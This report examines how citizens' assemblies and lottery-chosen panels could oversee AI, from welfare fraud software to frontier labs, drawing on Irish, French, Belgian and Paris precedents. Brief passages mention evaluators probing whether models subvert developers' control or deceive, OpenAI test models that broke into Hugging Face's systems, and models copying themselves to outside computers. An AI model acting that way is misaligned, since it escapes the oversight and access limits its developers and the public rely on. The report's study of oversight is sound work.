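The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates two opportunities for a panel to supervise a system. Public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, such as software for deciding who is entitled to public benefits. They must set out who could be affected, how those people could be harmed and what will happen if they are. A panel could review the draft assessment while the public body can still change it. The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights, to a national regulator, normally within 15 days. The regulator could pass a summary to the panel. The Act does not require the public body or the regulator to involve a panel chosen by lottery.

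There is time to arrange this supervision because amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Public registers can help a panel choose what to supervise. The Dutch government's register lists over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public organisations, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). Members should treat each entry as the agency's own case for its system. The entry for Smart Check, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, was last edited in September 2025 and marks the system as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats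 groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the live trial had cast doubt on this two years earlier.

Dutch law already goes further than any of this for welfare systems. According to the explanatory notes to Amsterdam's 2025 ordinance, the national Participation Act requires every municipality to let people affected by the Act give advice early, including unsolicited advice, and to provide the support and information they need to do so. They must also be able to put subjects on the agenda of regular meetings with the authority. Most cities meet this duty with a council or panel of clients. Amsterdam lets its executive choose the members, but the duty as the notes describe it would also allow a city to draw them by lottery from its list of claimants.

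## Assemblies for frontier AI models and company rules

A city can stop using fraud software it doubts, but private companies own frontier models and decide for themselves what the models may do and when to train the next one. Three of these companies have asked the public about such decisions, and since 2025 outsiders have proposed giving the public a more independent role.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have tried

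In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views on how AI should be used. Landemore, one of the programme's advisers, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

One of the ten teams was a partnership between the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team recruited 1,067 people: 528 from around the world, 327 from a youth network and 212 in Taiwan. It recruited them through newsletters, social media and professional contacts, not by lottery. In the international group, about 65% were men, 52% lived in the UK and 52% worked in or around AI.

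Participants voted on each other's statements in Polis, first about which AI issues mattered most. At least 70% agreed on 307 of the 389 statements. The team then asked whether a chatbot should change its answers on subjects such as women's rights to suit local law and culture. The youth group reached 70% agreement on only two of 51 statements, while the Taiwanese group did so on 43 of 75. Devine and colleagues infer that people who agree on broad questions may disagree on narrower ones. That is plausible, but the gap between the two groups means the result also depended on who was voting.

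The team also had a language model sort the statements into themes, but the vote totals for each theme are hard to use. Statements favouring universal principles won 77% of the votes for or against them, while statements favouring adaptation to local context won 71%. Statements in a third theme, careful regulation, won 93% but took no position on universal principles versus local context. OpenAI could have learned more from individual statements. For example, participants voted 195 to 74 against the idea that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if that country does not respect human rights. OpenAI received the results, but no decision depended on them, and Devine and colleagues list connecting deliberation to power among the next steps.

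In August 2025, OpenAI compared survey responses from about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages that conflicted with respondents' views and declined to change others. Respondents gave their views individually, without deliberating.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans for a "constitution", the written set of values and instructions that Anthropic uses to train its models. Anthropic trained an experimental model on this public version. According to Landemore, the model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own text. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024), the experiment led the company to add one principle to that model's constitution, on respect for disability rights. But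 a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

Over one week in 2025, Anthropic also had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews reached far more people than any assembly could, but all of them already used Claude, and they did not hear each other's answers.

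Meta came closest to real deliberation. In 2022 it ran a forum with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment on its virtual-reality platform. Two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Rose (2026), who helped build Meta's programme and now works for IBM, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the programme has grown into a consortium of several companies.

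Landemore thinks Meta proved that deliberation can work at a large scale, but she doesn't name a Meta rule that changed as a result. Rose himself writes that many early experiments of this kind were seen as "nice to have" and easily kept separate from core governance. A company could do better by announcing beforehand which rule is open to change and what result would change it.

### The stag hunt

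On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Landemore and Audrey Tang argued 11 days later that this agreement would not stop the race. The competition between labs is part of a larger one between the United States and China, which American labs and officials use as their main argument against binding rules.

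Landemore and Tang compare both contests to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a parable by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing trust that the others will stay. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead one lab or country can gain by racing ahead.

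A lab's decision to slow down can depend heavily on how much it trusts its rivals. Suppose a slowdown is worth 10 to a lab if everyone joins, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. The lab should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will. With four rivals who are each 90% likely to slow down, the chance is 66% (0.9 to the power of 4), so the lab slows down. If each is only 85% likely, the chance falls to 52% and the lab races, even though it would prefer that everyone slow down.

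Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires someone to check whether each lab is keeping its pace, and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators inside the labs could do the checking, but the labs hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival has little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

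The argument depends on the players' preferences. If a lab does better by racing whether or not its rivals slow down, proof that they have slowed down won't persuade it to do the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which calls for penalties. Landemore and Tang reject that description because an uncontrolled race could ruin the winner too. President Trump seems to disagree. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

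Lay members also couldn't inspect a training run, so they would have to rely on the evaluators. They could still choose the evaluators and decide what level of risk is too high, which would fix two of the weaknesses that Landemore and Tang identify. It is unclear whether the Chinese or US government would believe them.

### What became of the evaluator pledges

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic has done more to keep that promise. By 15 October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.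 Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
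- Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

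Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

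An assembly could make good use of the right to report a refusal, for example by asking OpenAI in public why it would not confirm what an employee had told Apollo. But the two programmes cover only American companies, so Washington can't use them to learn what a Chinese lab is doing, which is the information most needed for Landemore and Tang's larger stag hunt.

### From chatbots to a global assembly

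Landemore's other proposal would give the public a say on what AI is for. She would prefer to hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, but she fears there may not be time. She therefore suggests three tiers that run at different speeds:

1. Chatbots ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion users a month. Language models turn the answers into a short draft within months and show where regions disagree.
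2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. They test its recommendations and correct the reasons the models gave for them.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies consider the main issues, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier texts.

If AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect, the world would at least have the first draft. With more time, the slower tiers would take over.

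The first tier's huge number of participants would not make it representative. Suppose one person in eight uses a chatbot, and 60% of users but only 40% of everyone else want AI tutors in schools. Overall support is 42.5%, yet a consultation of users would show about 60%, whether it reached a thousand people or a hundred million. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That precedent is awkward for a plan based on urgency, because the United States took more than a century to guarantee women the vote.

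The models could also distort the draft. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than exists around the world. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of positions taken and abandoned, though a few labs would still control all the models.

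The second tier has the same weakness as any panel that reviews a finished text, because the draft has already framed the discussion. Organisers could have a third of the online groups deliberate without seeing the draft. If those groups raised issues that the others never mentioned, the draft probably narrowed the others' debate.

### A council that chooses model constitutions

The most specific proposal, from *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), is a council of 100 randomly selected U.S. citizens, representative of the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a company would have to train a model on one of them to qualify for federal contracts.

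Labs and research organisations could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The council would choose among these rather than write its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse each submission for gaps and risks and test how models trained on it behaved. If AI's abilities outgrew a chosen constitution, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

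Companies could ignore the council, but they would have to give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and he thinks large firms and other customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. The potential loss of business would give the council a sanction without a law that regulates AI development directly.

However, the sanction affects only what companies want to sell. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still being tested, so a rule about purchases would not have covered them. A constitution also does not limit how powerful the next model may be, because it governs only how a model should behave. Frazier's council would therefore do little to slow the race that worries Landemore and Tang.

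CAISI would have a lot of influence over the council because it would probably help prepare the briefing and analyse the submissions, and it could decide when to reopen the question. Members would need their own technical staff to challenge its advice. Members might also choose three documents that labs already use, which would change nothing at first. Reserving one of the three places for a constitution from outside the industry would prevent this, but it might force members to approve a worse text.

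### Other routes to a global assembly

Connected by Data listed several alternatives to deliberative review in 2024. A single global assembly can produce one agreed text, while a network of local dialogues reaches more people in their own languages, but someone must then reconcile the results. Paying existing assemblies to consider AI saves months of recruitment but lets the experts who pay them choose the question. Landemore's tiered model combines large online platforms, local dialogues and a global assembly.

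Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, summarise the next steps in the resulting options paper: attach an assembly to an institution ("institutional docking"), invest in deliberation at scale, create infrastructure for learning, and work with social movements. Patel and Wilson help to run the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which launched in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. They planned for it to begin deliberating about AI in early 2026, but the assembly it held that year was on food and climate.

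The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign aimed at the United Nations. Connected by Data, its interim secretariat, launched a white paper in July 2026 around the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva, then published steps for including citizens in the next one. By September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The campaign is still at a preparatory stage, and its results will depend on whether the Dialogue gives citizens a place.

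That place is far from certain. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) describes co-leading a session in Geneva with three aims: connecting separate scientific efforts, strengthening the institutions that evaluate AI, and supporting open science. Meeting these aims would help an assembly get reliable evidence but would not give it a role.

Tang has long wanted assemblies to work at several levels. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, she told OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba that global deliberation needs "multiple zooming levels", including online and offline assemblies of randomly selected people. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduced an October 2026 interview with Tang by arguing that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals. In the five American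 polls that Hendrix compares, for example, between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording. An assembly could ask those people how long a delay they would accept and what they would give up for it.

### Speed

A full-scale assembly takes most of a year, whereas OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors just over nine weeks after Altman's pledge. An assembly asked to judge a particular model could easily report after the company had replaced it.

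Landemore's reply is to start with the fastest tier. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, which distinguishes four jobs for an assembly, proposes setting the limits before an emergency. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests that lottery-chosen panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. Its evidence is ten European Citizens' Panels with about 2,000 members in total, which show that people from many countries can deliberate together, but not that they can do so quickly. The recent panel on democratic resilience took three months to hold three sessions.

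Deciding in advance is the strongest of these replies. A standing assembly could recommend, for example, that a company stop training a model if two independent evaluators find that it can copy itself to outside computers. The company could restart only after a third evaluator had checked the fix. Evaluators could apply that rule within days. For dangers that no rule covers, the assembly would also have to say who decides and how soon that person must explain the decision.

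### Hazardous and classified information

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see the information instead and publish their evidence and conclusions.

Assembly members could work from those conclusions. Suppose evaluators find that a model raises the share of untrained people who can complete a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 25%. Members could discuss whether the company should release the model without knowing what the task is, but they would need to know how many people took part in the test, how the model compares with a search engine, and whether any evaluator disagrees. Even with that information, they would have to trust that the 25% figure is correct.

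That trust is weakest where the information is most dangerous. Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. SecureBio, the non-profit that reviews its work on chemical and biological weapons, is on the lowest, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights. Until that happens, an assembly would have the least independent evidence on chemical and biological weapons, one of the most important subjects it could review.

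Members could reduce the problem by choosing two evaluators to read the redacted passages and report whether anything in them would change the published conclusion. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* instead proposes recording every hearing of its juries in an open ledger. An open record suits a jury on jobs, but a jury on safety would need closed sessions.

Government secrets are harder to handle. If assembly members needed security clearance, officials would decide who could serve, and people with relatives abroad might be excluded more often. Rose would let the public set values and priorities while experts manage matters such as national security out of public view. This protects the secrets, but the public can't tell whether the experts followed its priorities.

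### Jurisdiction and states that refuse

A global assembly would have no legal power over OpenAI, Google or a Chinese lab. Landemore accepts this and compares the text the assembly would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite. States that refused to take part would damage their reputations and could also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power.

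The threat would work best on countries that depend on others for chips and computing power, and least well on the United States, where most of the leading labs are. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed a slowdown so far. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Trump dismissed the labs' warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition".

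If China refused to allow recruitment, the assembly would also have a weaker claim to represent world opinion. About one in six people live in China, so a representative assembly of 100 would need about 17 Chinese members. If China did allow recruitment, the US government might doubt that those members could speak freely. Organisers could let members vote in secret and publish the results with and without each large country, which would at least show whether one country's members had decided the outcome.

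National lawmakers would be a more useful audience for an assembly. The proposed US FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators in frontier labs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that testers can't change what companies do without other tools to back them up. Passing strong rules will be hard even after the Democrats' large gains in November 2026. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

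American states can act sooner. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a pattern of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assembly of Californians would represent less than 1% of humanity, but it would advise a government with authority over companies based in California.

### Who pays

Landemore asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to commit money and their own platforms to the consultation. She proposes that the United Nations convene the final assembly, so that the process doesn't end up belonging to the companies that started it. By then, however, the consultation would have used the companies' models to ask the questions, summarise the answers and write the first draft.

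Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. The same standard would rule out an assembly that has to ask Anthropic for next year's budget. Companies could instead pay a fixed amount, covering several years, into a fund that the UN or a national parliament controls, before anyone chooses the questions or the members. They would have no right to withdraw the money if they disliked the assembly's answers.

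## How recommendations become decisions

Funding an assembly in advance can protect it from its funders, but doesn't oblige anyone to act on its recommendations. Whether anyone must act depends on the power the assembly receives at the start.

### Six powers an assembly could have

Suppose the welfare office's fraud software has been running for a year, and an assembly recommends that no payment should stop because of a flag alone. What happens next depends on which of these powers the assembly holds:

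| Power | What it needs | Effect on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A mandate from the minister | None, unless the minister chooses to act |
| Duty to reply | A public promise or, better, a statute with a deadline | The minister can leave it unchanged but has to publish reasons |
| Right to put items on an agenda | A change to the rules of the parliament or city council | Elected members have to debate the proposal and vote on it |
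| Power to delay | A statute setting out what the assembly can hold up, and for how long | The office has to wait before it launches a new version or renews the contract |
| Referral to a referendum | A constitution or statute that lets the assembly call one | Voters decide months later, and the software runs in the meantime unless someone suspends it |
| Binding decision | A statute that hands over the decision, or a contract that depends on it | The office has to change the software or switch it off |

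A power to delay is harder to use on software that is already running. Holding up a launch leaves things as they were, but suspending a live system means caseworkers have to take over its claims at short notice. The power is therefore easier to apply to changes, such as a new version or a new group of claimants. Britain's House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year but can't veto them.

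A referendum suits a question like whether the police may use live facial recognition at all, but it is a poor way to choose between wrongly flagging 4% and 10% of honest claimants.

*Democratic AI is Possible*, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, sets out a scale called the Democracy Levels, which includes a useful step between requiring an authority to reply and binding it to a decision. At level 0, the authority decides alone. At level 1, an assembly informs the authority, which interprets the answer as it likes. This level covers advice whether or not the authority has a duty to reply. At level 2, the assembly writes a complete rule that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under a procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3, the assembly's decisions are binding. At level 4, a set condition automatically starts a binding process, so the authority no longer chooses when to ask.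 At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

Level 2 would work well for the fraud software. The assembly's rule on payments could take effect after 60 days unless the minister vetoed it in writing. If the minister stalled, the new rule would take effect, whereas under a duty to reply, stalling leaves the software as it is.

The levels measure how much power an authority has given up, not how good the process is. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, although its designers never meant it to represent the public. The Board's wider policy opinions reach only level 1. Anthropic's public constitution exercise moved at most from level 0 to level 1, but could have reached level 2 if the company had settled in advance how it would accept or reject the results. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving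 up the scale too early, because an authority could bind itself to a decision made by badly informed or unrepresentative people. An authority could limit that risk by making a decision binding for only two years.

An authority may also promise something it can't deliver, so *Democratic AI is Possible* treats commitment and the ability to bind as separate tests. A minister's speech, for example, doesn't bind the next minister. The obstacle can also be technical. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so they could keep using the model even if an assembly ordered the developer to withdraw it.

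### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland's assemblies could only advise. Changing the Irish constitution takes an act of parliament and then a referendum. Six proposed amendments have followed from assemblies' recommendations:

| Subject | Source of the recommendation | Referendum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | Constitutional Convention | May 2015 | 62% for |
| Lower minimum age for presidents | Constitutional Convention | May 2015 | 73% against |
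| Abortion | Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 | May 2018 | 66% for |
| Removing the offence of blasphemy | Constitutional Convention | October 2018 | 65% for |
| Recognising families not based on marriage | Assembly on gender equality | March 2024 | 68% against |
| Replacing the clause on women's duties in the home | Assembly on gender equality | March 2024 | 74% against |

The Constitutional Convention of 2012–2014 had 33 politicians alongside 66 members of the public, so it wasn't a pure citizens' assembly. Including politicians may have helped its recommendations through parliament, but it also gave politicians a chance to influence them.

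Voters rejected half of the six amendments, so an assembly's support does not guarantee a majority. The 2024 results are harder to interpret because voters did not vote on the assembly's own proposals. On care, the assembly wanted to require the state to take reasonable measures to support carers, but the government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. Some people who voted against the government's text might have supported the stronger version.

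The assembly's recommendations on abortion also took time to become law. The assembly voted in April 2017, a parliamentary committee reviewed its recommendations, voters approved the change in a referendum in May 2018, and the new law followed in December 2018. Twenty months is quick for a constitutional change, but software may go through several versions in that time.

The threshold for passing a referendum can determine whether an assembly's recommendation takes effect. In 2004, a 160-member assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system, and almost 58% of voters supported it the following year. As Barry and colleagues recount, the government had required 60%, so the voting system did not change. Any assembly that can call a referendum on AI should know the threshold before it starts work.

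### Why nobody agrees on what France adopted

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had no guarantee that its recommendations would become decisions. President Macron created it after the Yellow Vests protests, and its 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020. They had to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030.

Macron promised to pass the convention's proposals on "unfiltered" to the government, parliament or voters. But the formal mandate committed the government only to respond publicly, according to Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021). The president couldn't have promised more on parliament's behalf, because under the French constitution only parliament passes laws. So the convention looked much more powerful to the public than it was.

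The Convention produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three of them: a tax on dividends, a speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the constitution's preamble. He offered a referendum on a different constitutional amendment, under which France would "guarantee" the protection of the environment. Senators objected to that word, and the government abandoned the referendum in July 2021. Parliament passed a climate law the same month.

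Counts of how many proposals France adopted vary widely. According to Modern Ghana, the government claimed in February 2021 that it had implemented 75 and was working on another 71. Those 146 were all the proposals Macron hadn't rejected. European Alternatives, a campaign group, found that the state had effectively implemented only 15.

Three other counts separate partial from full adoption. Two date from 2021: Courant's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* and *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, which Foulon and Delage wrote for the consultancy Carbone 4. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) had four more years of evidence for the third, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*.

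| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or in modified form | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Foulon and Delage | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The two counts from 2021 nearly agree on how many proposals were adopted unchanged. They differ mainly on roughly 50 proposals that Courant classifies as rejected and Foulon and Delage classify as partly adopted. Anyone making such a count has to decide how much of a proposal must remain for it to qualify as partly adopted.

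For example, the Convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the government cut the limit to two and a half. Foulon and Delage say the ban affected only five routes, none of them profitable for Air France. DemocracyNext later described the ban as following the Convention's recommendation. Both descriptions are accurate, and someone counting outcomes could reasonably put the measure in any column except the first.

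Advertising raises the same problem. The Convention wanted to ban advertisements for the most polluting products. According to a comparison by Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), the bill instead provided for informing consumers about the products with the most excessive impact in each category. Both measures address the same subject, but informing consumers probably has a very different effect from banning advertisements.

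Governments can also count related spending as implementation. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully implemented but that were missing from the 2021 budget bill. One was support for compostable packaging. The government pointed to €80 million to help local councils deal with organic waste, which is useful but isn't what the convention's members had asked for.

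Some measures also took effect only after the first counts, which may explain part of the higher figure for full adoption in 2025. Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the Convention had more influence than people generally assume, and that some of its ideas were new to the political debate. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. The Swiss assembly's proposal to tax job losses, which set no rate, would probably have done badly with that government.

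At their final meeting, members of the Convention gave the government's decisions an average of 2.5 out of 10 for how far they brought the 40% target within reach. Natura Sciences reported that a source at the environment ministry called such criticism unsurprising and said there was open disagreement on some measures, such as a crime of "ecocide".

The breadth of the question caused part of the trouble. Verfassungsblog argues that a broad mandate leads to a long list of unrelated measures, from which a government can pick the ones it likes. An assembly on AI could reduce the problem by answering a narrower question and writing a test for whether each recommendation has been adopted. For the fraud software, the test might be that an auditor has checked the past three months' records and found no payment stopped because of a flag alone.

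### Standing assemblies in East Belgium, Paris and Brussels

The French Convention dissolved soon after the government replied, so its members had no official role in what followed. A standing assembly can keep questioning the government after it replies. East Belgium, Paris and Brussels have set up three quite different kinds of standing assembly.

East Belgium, Belgium's German-speaking region, has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies by law in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses the topics, and a separate assembly of up to 50 people, chosen by lottery, deliberates on each one. Parliament, the government or 100 residents can suggest a topic to the Council. Council members come from earlier assemblies and serve for 18 months, with a third leaving every six months. This is the same rotation proposed earlier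 for supervising software.

The East Belgian parliament must discuss an assembly's recommendations in public with the assembly's members and explain any rejection. The Council then follows what happens next. The system has continued beyond a single subject, with early assemblies covering care, inclusive schooling and housing, but parliament can still reject every recommendation. The Council can also keep track of a parliament of 25 members more easily than it could a large country's parliament.

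Paris has a citizens' assembly of 100 members, chosen by lottery and all replaced at the end of each term. They can pick a subject and draft a local bill on it. The city wrote the assembly's role into the city council's rules in 2021. In the summer of 2024, the council adopted the assembly's Citizen Bill on homelessness. Claudia Chwalisz, in the collection by Barry and colleagues, calls this the first time a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly.

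Members began with 43 ideas. In three workshops, they discussed the ideas with politicians and civil servants, checking what the city was already doing and what they could combine or adapt. That left 20 measures, which the assembly approved unanimously before the council voted. Opposition parties could attend every full meeting. The city promised a review after a year.

This avoids the French Convention's problem of officials rewriting the proposals after the members have gone home, but it also gives officials a chance to talk members out of proposals the city doesn't want to carry out. Chwalisz's account relies on the assembly's secretary general, and her organisation designs standing assemblies, so neither is disinterested. She also wrote before the one-year review, so her evidence shows that the bill passed but not whether it helped homeless people. If an assembly used this method for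 the fraud software, it should publish its original ideas beside the final ones, with the reason for each change and who asked for it.

In one of Brussels' two systems, the regional parliament has, since 2021, formed temporary committees of 45 residents, chosen by lottery, and 15 elected members. The first considered the rollout of 5G mobile networks. A subject can come from parliament or from a petition with 1,000 signatures. The residents' votes are advisory and only the politicians' votes count formally, but politicians who oppose a recommendation the residents support have to explain why. The committee reports on progress after about six months.

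The city's permanent climate assembly, announced in November 2022, brings in about 100 new people for each round. A smaller group from the outgoing assembly stays on to choose the next subject and check what the government has done.

None of the three can force a government to adopt its proposals, but each has a regular place in the government's timetable, which makes it harder to leave them unanswered. DemocracyNext also suggests an online tracker for every recommendation and a committee of former members, chosen by lottery, to monitor progress.

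### Why supervision needs a permanent body

A panel doing a single review finishes when it issues its statement, but a panel supervising an AI system needs members who are still serving when the next quarter's figures arrive. In France, the most thorough independent count of what happened to the Convention's recommendations came five years after the Convention finished. That is too long to wait when a welfare office might replace its software twice in the same period.

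One-off assemblies also depend on people's willingness to campaign afterwards. After France's 2025 assembly on the school day, an organiser hoped that local elections would keep its proposals under discussion; if not, he and the members would try to raise them in the 2027 presidential election, according to *French citizens' assembly calls for school reforms*. That might work for school hours, which most families care about, but few voters will base their vote on the error rate in benefit checks.

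East Belgium's split between a council and separate assemblies would suit the oversight of AI systems particularly well. A council of 24 could read the quarterly figures and call a new assembly of 40 when the software's approval comes up for renewal. Council members who had worked with the office for a year would share what they had learned with the newcomers, who would make the final decision.

The council could also use level 4 of the Democracy Levels. If the software wrongly flagged more than 5% of a large group for two quarters in a row, the rules would require an assembly within 30 days. Officials could not use an upcoming election as a reason to delay it. The law should also make the council hard to abolish, so that it doesn't end the way Amsterdam's Participation Council did.

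### Edinburgh's call for an assembly on AI

The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) calls on the UK government to establish a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society that would give the people most affected, including children, a continuing role in decisions.

This recommendation came from the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, a one-day event held on 26 March 2026. Its 99 stakeholders came from government, the National Health Service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public, but they were not chosen by lottery. The event was not a citizens' assembly, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a "stakeholder assembly".

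Participants covered infrastructure, adoption and ethics in three sessions. In each, they heard short expert presentations and then split into groups at 13 tables, where they talked in pairs before a group discussion. The groups wrote policy actions on cards, and facilitators grouped the cards on a wall and marked duplicates. The university turned the results into 16 recommendations, which it describes as its own, shaped by the discussions but not a verbatim record of them.

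Several tables independently asked for the standing assembly, which is decent evidence that people who work on AI policy would welcome one, but isn't evidence that the public would. A 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey that the university cites is more relevant to public opinion. The survey found that 60% of UK adults don't feel they have a meaningful say in government decisions about AI, though they may prefer a remedy other than a standing assembly.

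The university also has a stake in the proposal, because it recommends itself as the assembly's institutional partner. At least ten of the day's 13 speakers worked there. The university's experience running deliberations is a good reason to consider it, but a government could choose the partner by open competition and exclude institutions whose AI research the assembly might discuss.

Some of the wording became weaker before any minister had replied. According to the University of Edinburgh, participants wanted a statutory requirement that any private access to Scottish health data benefit the public. The printed recommendation was for "improved mechanisms and guidance" to ensure such a benefit, which a government could provide without passing a law. The Paris workshops let members see this kind of dilution.

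The proposal also omits details that would determine the assembly's influence. The University of Edinburgh wants it to be "sustained and properly resourced" but does not specify its size, its budget, which power from the scale above it would have, or a deadline for the government's reply. A government could meet the request with a panel that meets once a year and has no designated body to advise.

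### What assemblies cost and how long they take

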